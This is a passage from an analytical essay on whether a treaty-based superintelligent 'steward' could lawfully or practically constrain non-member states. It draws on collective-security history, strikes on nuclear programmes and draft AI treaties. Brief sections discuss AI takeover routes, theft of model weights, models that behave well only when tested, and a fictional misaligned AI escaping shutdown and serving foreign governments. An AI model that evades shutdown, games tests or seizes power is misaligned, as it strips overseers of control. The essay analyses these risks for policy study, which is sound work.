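| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | Russia | None | Yes | Assembly demanded withdrawal |

The later cases fit this pattern fairly well, with one exception. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians from their own government, although Libya had not invaded another country. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained. After NATO's bombing helped to bring down Gaddafi, the Russian and Chinese governments complained that NATO had gone far beyond its mandate, and they have since been much less willing to let similar resolutions through. The Council can therefore authorise force without an invasion, but an invasion makes agreement easier.

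The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that states sometimes go to war without the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and Britain could not win the Council's support, with France threatening a veto, and invaded anyway. Although they cited earlier resolutions, they were not enforcing a collective decision.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was as open as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Russia vetoed the Security Council's resolution, and 141 countries in the General Assembly demanded that it withdraw, but no country sent an army to defend Ukraine. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* estimates that after four years the war had killed or wounded more than 1.5 million soldiers and the West had spent $300 billion supporting Ukraine. Other countries were willing to spend heavily, but not to fight a state with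 thousands of nuclear warheads.

Six crises are too few to establish a general rule, and the conditions overlap. The two states that vetoed resolutions about their own actions also had nuclear weapons, so the table cannot show which obstacle mattered more. Nuclear weapons probably did, because the General Assembly offered a way around the veto in both cases and no government used it to fight.

Of the three imagined holdouts, only the chip-poor state is as vulnerable to collective force as North Korea was in 1950 or Iraq was in 1990. The other two, the middle power and a leading AI power such as the United States or China, would have nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

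### Critics and defenders

Inis Claude, an American political scientist known for his work on collective security, sympathised with its aims but thought the theory unrealistic. It assumes that nearly all states will face a single aggressor with at most one or two accomplices. It also requires governments to trust the system with their survival. By 1992 he had held for about 30 years that nobody should take seriously the prospect of putting it into practice.

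John Mearsheimer, a leading realist (realists hold that states compete for power because no authority stands above them), questioned in the 1990s whether states could trust collective security. The system exists because some states may turn aggressive, but if any state might, all of them have reason to fear one another and keep their own alliances and armies. A country that gave those up and relied on collective security would be in deep trouble if the others failed to come to its defense.

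Mearsheimer listed nine requirements for collective security, and several of them fit the record closely. Governments must agree on who the aggressor is, as they did not over Iran. They must be willing to act against their friends, share the burden, and accept an automatic duty to go to war, which democracies dislike promising in advance. They must also act quickly. Kuwait's liberation came almost seven months after Iraq invaded, and he doubted that other small countries would find that reassuring. A response that slow would be far too late for AI, since a holdout could build a large data centre in less time.

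Andreatta accepts most of this as a criticism of the maximalist version, which he thinks would be dangerous as well as unrealistic. But he rejects the conclusion that the idea is useless, because Korea and Kuwait show that joint action sometimes succeeds, and the norm that states should resist aggression has become part of how international society works. In a 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, John Ruggie granted that the United States had pursued its own interests after 1945, but argued that its leaders had also wanted institutions such as the UN for their own sake, over the objections of realists at home.

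The defenders of collective enforcement have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether it has worked. South Korea and Kuwait would probably have disappeared if other countries had not intervened. The expectation of resistance may also have deterred some invasions, though nobody can know how many. But collective enforcement succeeded only twice in the UN's first 46 years, which is too rarely for a government to stake its survival on it.

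The National Interest's *Collective Security Is America's Only Hope* treats the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers managed the continent together after Napoleon's defeat, as the first experience of collective security, and expresses hope for something similar with Russia and China. Mearsheimer objects that a concert is different from collective security, since its great powers co-operate only while it suits them and often settle matters among themselves at the expense of smaller states. A coalition led by the United States and China, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would be much closer to a concert. It might well be more effective than a system that required everyone's trust, but its strength would depend on an agreement that either power could abandon.

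### What a steward with its own forces would change

If the charter gave the steward its own means of enforcement, perhaps fleets of drones and the ability to disable computers remotely, the steward would serve as the standing force that Article 43 of the UN Charter called for but member states never supplied. It would also plan and command its own operations, as a general staff does.

A governing superintelligence would not need a leading power willing to fight. Truman and Bush had to persuade the American public, send hundreds of thousands of people overseas and accept that some would die. A superintelligence could act within hours, and no member state could leave enforcement to others. The victims of the Iran-Iraq War might have been better off under its protection.

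But governments' reluctance to send troops has also prevented many bad wars. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* says that with its own army, the UN "would already be a world government". Members of the UN kept their soldiers under their own control partly for that reason. Under a steward, they would lose the option of refusing to send troops, which has been the one check that every country, however weak, could exercise for itself. In 1950, governments that were winning in Korea raised their aims and sent their troops to the Chinese border. If none of its members' people died in a steward's wars, those members would have less reason to keep their aims modest.

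The veto would disappear only if the founders agreed to give it up. They could write a charter in which no member can block action against an aggressor, but the leading AI powers would have little reason to sign it. If the founders kept kill switches, as in MacAskill's draft, any founder could stop the steward from acting against that founder or its allies. The founders would then have the same protection that the five permanent members have now, and holdouts would again lack it. Removing the switches would fix this unfairness, but people would lose their last means of stopping an AI that had gone wrong.

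A steward could help to establish facts. It might trace a cyberattack or work out which army fired first, and it could have searched Iraq's records far more thoroughly than a few hundred inspectors. Governments would still have to believe its findings, though, and in most of these crises they did not disagree about the facts. In 1980, for example, everyone knew that Iraq's army had crossed into Iran. The members would also have to decide whether secretly training a powerful AI counts as breaking the peace, and a more intelligent investigator cannot settle that for a state that never accepted their rules.

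Nuclear weapons would probably remain the hardest obstacle. A steward that could not counter them would face the same choice over a nuclear-armed holdout that Western governments faced over Hungary and Ukraine, with its members' cities at risk. A superintelligence might eventually find a way to locate every missile or disable their launch systems. But unless it did so in secret and all at once, the holdout would see its deterrent disappearing and might threaten to use its weapons while it still could.

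## Force to stop a holdout from building its own superintelligence

Charter members who attacked a holdout's data centres to stop it training a dangerous AI would be striking first, because the holdout would not have invaded anyone. In Korea and Kuwait, other states came to help only after an army had crossed a border. International law almost always forbids striking first unless the Security Council has authorised it. A few such attacks might still be morally right, but the attackers would have to be sure of things that governments have often got wrong, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could itself cause a catastrophe.

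### What the law allows before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from threatening or using force against another state, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If a holdout used its AI to wreck a member's power stations, the member could fight back, as long as it used no more force than needed to end the attack.

Pre-emption means striking just before an attack begins. Lawyers usually judge it by the *Caroline* formula, named after an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada until British forces crossed into New York State in 1837 and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. Governments still disagree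 about whether Article 51 of the UN Charter allows pre-emption. If it does, members could probably strike a holdout that was about to launch an AI-run attack on them, but they could not strike one four months into a training run, because they would still have time to deliberate.

Preventive force goes further, because it targets a danger that is not yet imminent. Few lawyers think states may use it on their own authority. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General concluded that a government with good evidence of such a danger should take it to the Security Council. Supporters of force reply that with superintelligence, the last chance to act may come long before the harm, so perhaps the legal test should be whether this is the last chance, not how soon the harm will arrive. But a government can claim a last chance on much weaker evidence than troops massing at a border. Self-defence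 is also a response to an attack, and a laboratory that accidentally loses control of its AI has not attacked anyone.

The plea of necessity fits accidents better. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break a duty if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the state it wrongs. One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker that Britain bombed outside British waters in 1967 to burn off the oil. No government protested. The International Court of Justice said in 1997 that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

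Superintelligence might meet that standard if MIRI is right, though most AI researchers would not call the danger certain. The other conditions are harder for the members to meet. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, and members that raced to build AI would have done so. Necessity also never excuses aggression, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, and attacking a working data centre in another country is more likely to count as aggression than destroying an abandoned ship at sea.

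Countermeasures are acts short of force that would normally break international law, but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking it. Members might suspend a trade treaty with the holdout, or perhaps disrupt its computers without damaging anything. They must normally ask the holdout to stop first, keep their response proportionate and, where possible, choose measures they can reverse. They can only respond to a breach of international law, and refusing to join the charter is not one. Running a reckless AI project might be, since states must not knowingly let their territory be used to harm others. But a state generally breaks a duty to prevent harm only when the harm happens, which would be too late here. Members would do better to argue that the holdout had broken its duty to assess the risk to its neighbours, because it could break that duty long before any harm happened.

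### Why members cannot waive a holdout's rights

The parties to MIRI's draft treaty would agree not to treat a strike that met the treaty's conditions as an act of aggression. This promise does not solve the problem, because the right not to be attacked belongs to the holdout and only the holdout can give it up. Whatever the parties had agreed, the holdout could still complain of aggression.

Under the promise, the parties would agree not to punish one another for such strikes. They would still have to apply any sanctions the Security Council ordered against the attacker, because their duties under the UN Charter come first. States outside the treaty would not be bound by the promise and could lawfully help the holdout defend itself.

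### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that destroying it once it was running would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. The Security Council rejected this last-chance argument. On 19 June its members, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but they imposed no sanctions.

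Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France never rebuilt, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam had wanted a bomb all along, and that without the raid he might have had one when he invaded Kuwait. That is possible, but the 1991 war and the inspections after it were what ended the programme.

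Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is better evidence that force can work. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to know whether the government would otherwise have tried.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, and the IAEA's board had just found that Iran had breached its inspection duties. But American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb, so the strikes look preventive rather than pre-emptive.

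The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). But inspectors have since been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. Before the American strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the 90 per cent that a bomb needs, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026).

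The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the attack as illegal. Iran hit targets in Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. Iran reaffirmed that it would never develop nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end its sanctions. The two countries set a 60-day limit, which they could extend, for negotiating a final deal. Fighting broke out again within weeks, though the talks continued. By December President Trump was casting doubt on the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

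In August experts thought Iran might still have enough uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi,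 replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect.

Ray Takeyh argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that recurring strikes may delay Iran's nuclear ambitions without ending them, and may make its rulers more determined to work in secret. The strikes have probably delayed Iran, since rebuilding three enrichment plants is slow, but nobody outside the country can say by how much because inspectors can no longer see its uranium stockpile. A copied AI model would be even easier to hide than that uranium.

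### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for Article XII of their draft treaty, which permits "Protective Actions". Any party could take them if it had credible evidence that a state, whether or not it had joined, was trying to build superintelligence or imminently intended to. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then use cyber operations, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy hardware by military force.

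Under the draft, the attacker could not annex territory or use the action to change a government. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and then stop once the threat was over. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a deterrent works better when everyone knows what would trigger it, especially any government that wrongly believes it would benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence. They have a good point, because a threat that nobody has stated cannot deter anyone, and vague limits make accidental wars more likely.

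The draft's limits on force are weakest on who decides to use it. A single party could act on its own reading of the evidence, and the treaty's executive council would review the action only afterwards. The council's first members would be the United States and China, which are also the states most able to carry out such strikes. The draft also describes non-parties as acting "in violation of" its articles, although a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. And although the draft invokes Article 51, it could allow a strike over conduct that is far from an armed attack, such as a training run just above the draft's low limit or a team of scientists doing banned research.

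Under Article XV, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and spend that time giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making machinery. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The demand to give up its chips is easier to justify legally, because the state accepted that duty when it joined, whereas a holdout never did. Advance consent to an attack is much more doubtful, because states cannot waive the ban on aggression by treaty.

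Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not authorise force.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They reason that any rival with superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states therefore have reason to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. Each government knows this, they argue, so none dares to make an open bid for superintelligence.

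Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. The threats would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, governments would make these steps clear to their rivals, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals did not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. They do not want the standoff to be permanent, but they think a treaty with no threat of force behind it would fail.

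If this theory of deterrence is right, members could deter a leading AI power without a charter, but that power could deter them too. Any powerful outsider would see a steward as the kind of bid for dominance that, under this theory, rivals should sabotage. The members might insist that their project was for all humanity, but a government that had refused to join would have little reason to believe them.

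Nuclear deterrence is simpler than deterring a holdout from building superintelligence, because a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and nobody agrees on when a project becomes intolerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

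### Would states that understood the danger need enforcement?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a treaty against superintelligence would need strikes to enforce it. For the sake of argument, they accept the usual assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, a race could provoke a war with a rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent. It could also produce an AI that no one could control or, if the AI was controlled, concentrate so much power in a few hands that American democracy would not survive. A government that understood these risks would want to hold back if it expected others to do the same.

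They call this a trust dilemma. A state's payoffs in their example are:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(The printed table has the 0 and the 2 the wrong way round. As printed, holding back would be better whatever the other state did, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

If the chance that the other state holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Even very imperfect inspections could give a government that much confidence. For the same reason, Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict may be enough enforcement.

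The conclusion depends heavily on the 2. If a government thought that racing alone was worth 8, it would hold back only if it saw a better than one in three chance that the other state was holding back too. If it thought racing alone was worth 12, it would race even if it were certain that the other state was holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* contains a similar example, in which the United States builds its own AI because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't.

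The argument is convincing to governments that accept its premise about the danger, and those governments would probably be willing to accept a halt anyway. A holdout's leaders might instead think that their engineers could control the AI, or that the warnings were a trick to keep their country behind. Members should try explaining the danger first, because that would do far less harm than bombing, but they could not count on it working.

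### Five premises for an attack

A moral case for attacking a holdout's project needs all of these to be true:

1. The project endangers everyone.
2. The members detect it in time.
3. Lesser means have failed, or there is no time to try them.
4. The attack would work.
5. It would do less harm than it prevents.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. Supporters of an attack could fairly answer that a one-in-three chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal, but they would also have to count the people who would die in the other two-thirds of cases.

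**Danger.** The leading AI power comes closest to satisfying this premise, and the chip-poor state is furthest from it. Members would always be tempted to mistake a threat to their own lead for a threat to humanity. A rival's well-controlled AI might badly damage their interests without being likely to kill anyone.

**Detection.** Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is training. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which the United States believed was helping to make nerve gas for al-Qaeda. The factory made medicines, and the evidence for nerve gas, mainly one soil sample, never convinced most outside experts. A state with few chips could be attacked in a similar error if a foreign company built an ordinary cloud-computing centre there. In a leading AI power, the problem would be picking out one dangerous training run among many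 legitimate ones. A governing superintelligence might be much better at this than human analysts, but governments would then be going to war based on a machine's conclusions without being able to check its reasoning.

**Lesser means.** Members could almost always stop a project in the chip-poor state by cutting off its chips or pressuring the company behind it. A chip embargo on the middle power would probably leave several years to negotiate. Sanctions would be least likely to stop the leading AI power in time. The premise that lesser means would fail is therefore easiest to satisfy for the leading AI power, which would also be the most dangerous of the three to attack.

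**Chance of success.** After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq worked harder on nuclear weapons, and in secret. An attack on the chip-poor state might destroy its only large data centre, which it could not replace under an embargo. The middle power would have more sites and could hide copies of its models, and an attack might lead its public to support an AI programme they had barely noticed. A leading AI power would have dozens of sites, thousands of engineers and its own chip designers. The steward could improve the odds if it could disable a project without killing anyone, but the members would not know whether it could until it tried.

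Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, but also a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion. On average, the attack would prevent 400 million deaths and cause 200 million. If the project's risk were 4 per cent, the attack would prevent only 160 million deaths, fewer than it would cause. AI researchers' estimates of that risk differ by far more than this, so such a calculation could support almost any policy.

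A nuclear-armed state whose data centres were under attack might fire its missiles because it could not be sure that they weren't the next target. It also might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman note that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 did stay limited.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Johnson's government decided against it, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have deterred each other since. The officials who wanted to attack had overestimated how bad a Chinese bomb would be. Supporters of force against AI can answer that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a government, perhaps cannot be deterred. This difference makes the first premise matter more than any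 of the others.

Together, the premises could allow an attack on an advanced project in a weak state, but only if the evidence were very good and everything else had failed. But a weak state is also the easiest to attack on bad evidence, because it cannot retaliate. If members claimed a right to strike whenever they sincerely judged that a project endangered everyone, other governments could claim the same right, and a leading AI power outside the charter might well use it against the steward.

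## What happens if the steward cannot constrain a holdout

People who say that a steward "cannot" constrain a holdout may mean that it has no right to, or that it lacks the power. A steward could have one without the other. "Right" here means a moral right, since international law gives the charter's members very little authority over a holdout without the Security Council.

| | Has the power | Lacks the power |
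|---|---|---|
| **Has the right** | Stopping a reckless AI project in a weak state | Stopping the same project in a nuclear-armed state |
| **Has no right** | Running the chip-poor state's courts | Running a leading AI power's courts |

The same state can appear in several cells because the steward's right to act depends on the action, while its power to act depends mostly on the target state. If the steward has both, members still have to ask whether force would do more good than harm. If it has the power but not the right, it is itself a danger to outsiders. If it lacks the power, members have to live with whatever the holdout does, whether or not they would be entitled to stop it.

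### Power without the right

A steward might gain the power to rule everyone even if its founders wanted it to govern only their own countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, explains how the first project to build AI with general human-level abilities could become a world government without anyone choosing that outcome.

The argument assumes that developers can align the AI. Somebody still has to choose its goals, and in the obvious arrangement the project's governing board makes the final decision, including when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The board therefore controls the AI and any later AI that the first one designs. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project will have superintelligence while nobody else does. The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly,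 disarm every other country without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, in which case the board would give up power only if it chose to.

This depends on AI progress that is very fast, lasts a long time and needs little from anyone outside the project. Forethought considers an explosion in AI abilities fairly likely, but claims only that nobody can rule out one with all three features. Who runs the project also matters. A government can seize a company that is becoming too powerful. Other countries can threaten a single government with war, or withhold parts for making chips, until it shares its AI. A coalition is harder to check because it has more military strength, may control the whole chip supply chain, and leaves fewer rivals outside.

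A charter's founders would want many members so that fewer people could call it illegitimate, but each new member would leave the remaining outsiders less able to protect themselves. Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, because the members can resist any one of them that turns authoritarian. An outsider lacks this protection because it has no vote.

Outsiders who saw this coming might act first. Forethought warns that they could steal the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), take shortcuts on safety in their own projects, or attack data centres. The chip-poor state could do little except help someone else steal the weights. The nuclear-armed middle power might steal the weights or threaten an attack, while a leading AI power would be the most tempted to take shortcuts, because it has its own project to speed up. Fear of the steward could make a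 careful government reckless, which would then give the members a reason to intervene.

### Promises that a holdout could believe

Forethought would offer outsiders major benefits from the AI and credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty later, but would be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a holdout values staying independent at 10, being ruled by the steward at 2, and losing control of its own AI at 0. If it rushes to build a superintelligence, it expects a 70 per cent chance of staying independent and a 30 per cent chance of losing control, so rushing is worth 7. If it waits, it expects a 50 per cent chance of staying independent and a 50 per cent chance of being ruled by the steward, so waiting is worth 6. If members offered benefits worth an extra 2 for as long as it stayed independent,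 waiting would be worth 7, the same as rushing. If they instead convinced it that the chance of being ruled was 20 per cent, waiting would be worth 8.4 without any benefits.

Convincing a holdout to trust the members' promise would be difficult, because members would make it while outsiders could still hurt them but would have to keep it after that threat was gone. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes the same problem with promises to share AI's benefits, which a leading state could easily abandon as its lead grew. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders once Ukraine gave up its warheads, and seized Crimea 20 years later.

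Forethought also recommends that the project's first system of government be explicitly temporary, because people will design a better one after more thought and with help from advanced AI. That is sensible for the members, but a holdout could reasonably doubt that their successors would keep the promise to outsiders. The founders could address this by making that promise the one thing that later negotiations cannot change.

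A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would be difficult or expensive. Members could give a holdout things they cannot take back, such as drug recipes, factories, and security software that runs on the holdout's own computers. Online access to the steward would reassure the holdout less, because members could cut off that access. Members could also let a neutral state hold one of the keys the steward needs to act across a border. Unlike the founders' kill switches in MacAskill's draft, this key would block only the steward's actions against outsiders.

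Another option is for each side to be able to hurt the other. According to a critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the "AI 2040" plan relies partly on this, because the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips but would lose their own by doing so. The critique objects that a country whose economy relied less on chips might gain by triggering the destruction, and that an unstable leader might trigger it over something unrelated. Those are good reasons for the two powers to hesitate, but a holdout that could retaliate would still have more reason to trust the members than one that could not.

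By this reasoning, the chip-poor state, which most needs reassurance, would be the hardest to reassure. It has nothing to threaten anyone with, so it would depend on the neutral key and on the members' wish to look trustworthy. That wish could be quite strong if more powerful holdouts were watching how the members treated the chip-poor state.

### Could the AI itself respect outsiders' rights?

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest building AI that follows its users' instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the AI would look for clauses that the action might break and consider plausible readings of them. It would check any rulings by the treaty's tribunal, estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the risk was above a limit the parties had set. Maas and Olasunkanmi are describing AI agents that each government would use for its own work,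 such as trade or military planning, but founders could try to build a steward in the same way.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could forbid AI agents from severely interfering with the sovereignty of the governments that signed it, of their allies, or of any government. The choice would matter a great deal to a holdout, because if the treaty protected only its signatories, the steward could conquer every other state without violating it.

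A charter that protected every government would not be enough if members could amend it and the steward would follow the new text. The founders could make the protection a right that members cannot revoke without the outsider's consent, and train the steward to disregard any amendment that unlawfully removed it. The steward would then disobey its members on this one subject, which may alarm people who want to be able to correct it. But refusing to attack someone is much less alarming than refusing to be switched off, and the founders could build a steward that would refuse to attack but still accept shutdown.

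Someone would also have to interpret the promise. Suppose the steward wanted to hack into a holdout's data centre to check whether it was training a superintelligence. The members might call this self-defence, while the holdout might call it a severe interference with its sovereignty. Maas and Olasunkanmi find nothing in the Vienna Convention that prevents an AI from interpreting a treaty to guide its own behaviour, but the AI's interpretation would not bind anyone else. They also doubt that governments would want an AI that always chose the most impartial reading over a defensible one that favoured their own interests. A steward would work for all its members, so it might be impartial among them but biased against outsiders.

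The treaty could set up a special tribunal to keep the AI steward's readings of it tied to human judgement. Its judges could rule on imaginary cases in advance as well as on real disputes. Advance rulings would be useful because the steward might act within hours, while a court took months. A holdout would trust the tribunal only if outsiders could bring cases and help choose the judges. If no ruling covered a proposed action, the safest rule would be for the steward to wait, except in an emergency.

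The holdout would still have to believe that the AI worked as its builders claimed. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that the agents of 2025 were too unreliable for their scheme. An AI's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could stress-test the AI until they were all satisfied with how it interpreted the treaty. A sceptical outsider would want to run its own tests, but the close access this required would also make the steward easier to steal. Software companies have dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting foreign governments examine their code inside secure facilities. A similar arrangement might work here, though the outsider would have to repeat its tests whenever the members updated the AI.

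Treaty-following, if it worked, would make it harder for an official or a single member to turn the steward against outsiders. Outsiders would still be subject to domination, because their safety would depend on other people's engineering. Treaty-following would be most useful alongside the neutral key, which could block an attack even if the training had failed.

### What happened to the Baruch Plan

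If the steward could not constrain a leading power, the other states might decide not to create it. Something similar happened in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June that year Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the system was working.

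The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it insisted on keeping the veto. It had its own bomb programme by then, and under Baruch's plan it would have had to open its territory and stop work while the United States still had bombs. It also expected America's friends to outvote it in the new authority. At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement to go any further and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

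The ten states that voted for the authority did not create it without the Soviet Union. If they had, the United States would have given up its bombs while the Soviet Union built some, which no American president would have accepted. Historians disagree about whether better terms could have persuaded Stalin. His spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design, so he had little reason to stop.

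A charter that a leading AI power refused to join could fail as the Baruch Plan did in 1946, especially if it required members to limit their own AI while the holdout carried on. But a steward would give its members a superintelligence, while Baruch's proposed atomic authority would not have given its members a comparable capability, so they would be more tempted to go ahead without the holdout. Going ahead would avoid a deadlock like that of 1946 but might start an AI race.

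The great powers eventually agreed on something smaller. In 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries founded the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. If a charter failed, states might similarly agree to count chips, though eleven years would be a long time to wait for that agreement.

### Living alongside the outsiders

If the members went ahead, the steward could govern them and leave everyone else alone. This would be easiest with the chip-poor state, which could carry on much as before. It might also work with the middle power if AI progress were slow enough for the members to notice a dangerous project and prepare for it.

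Coexistence also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, cites a theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour defence in cyberspace. This is plausible because a defender with a very capable AI could find and repair the flaws in its own software before anyone exploited them. Defending against engineered diseases may be harder, because members can update a billion computers overnight but cannot vaccinate a billion people that quickly. Members might therefore be able to tolerate a careless holdout with a strong hacking AI but not one with a strong biology AI.

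The risk also grows with the number of holdouts. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that spread to the rest of the world, three of them would together pose a yearly risk of about 3 per cent, and thirty about 26 per cent. Members could reduce the damage by giving outsiders vaccines and security software, which would also protect members from epidemics and attacks that began abroad.

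A steward that can constrain only its members could still handle trade or rivers, but one meant to prevent dangerous AI would have to do better than a halt to AI development by the same states. A halt could also stop the members' own reckless projects, so the steward would have to add enough protection against outsiders to justify the risk of building it.

### Forbidden work that moves abroad

A ban among members would give some companies and researchers a reason to move to a holdout. They would need chips, electricity and a government willing to protect them, so the middle power would be the most likely host. The chip-poor state could host them only if somebody brought in the hardware.

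An AI might also move itself. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story set in 2027, the United States shuts down an AI called Agent-4 after experts judge that it is probably misaligned. Copies escape, and Agent-4 offers its services to other governments. The United States offers to share 15 per cent of its AI compute among governments that let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4, and it opens its own data centres to inspection in return. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4 despite experts' warnings, because they would rather run a powerful AI themselves than depend on an American one.

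The story is invented, but the motive is believable, because governments often accept dangerous technology to avoid depending on a rival, and the compute on offer would still have been under American control. To keep a forbidden AI out of a holdout, members might have to offer computers that the holdout could run itself, and they would then face the problem of what it did with them again.

Rodriguez and Cox are more optimistic about the hardware in their account of the "AI 2040" plan. About 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and they argue that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This argument is more reassuring about secret projects inside states that have agreed to be open than about a holdout, which would have no duty to declare anything and might run its project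 openly.

Moving the work abroad could also make it more dangerous. Suppose a ban covers 100 projects, and each one that moves abroad becomes five times as risky because nobody inspects it. If ten move and the rest stop, the total risk falls by half. If 20 move, the total risk stays the same, and if more than 20 move, it rises. A members-only steward is therefore more useful if its members include the companies and countries that make chips, because most projects would then have to stop instead of moving. Faster progress in algorithms would weaken this advantage, because projects that moved would need fewer chips.

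### Members that leave

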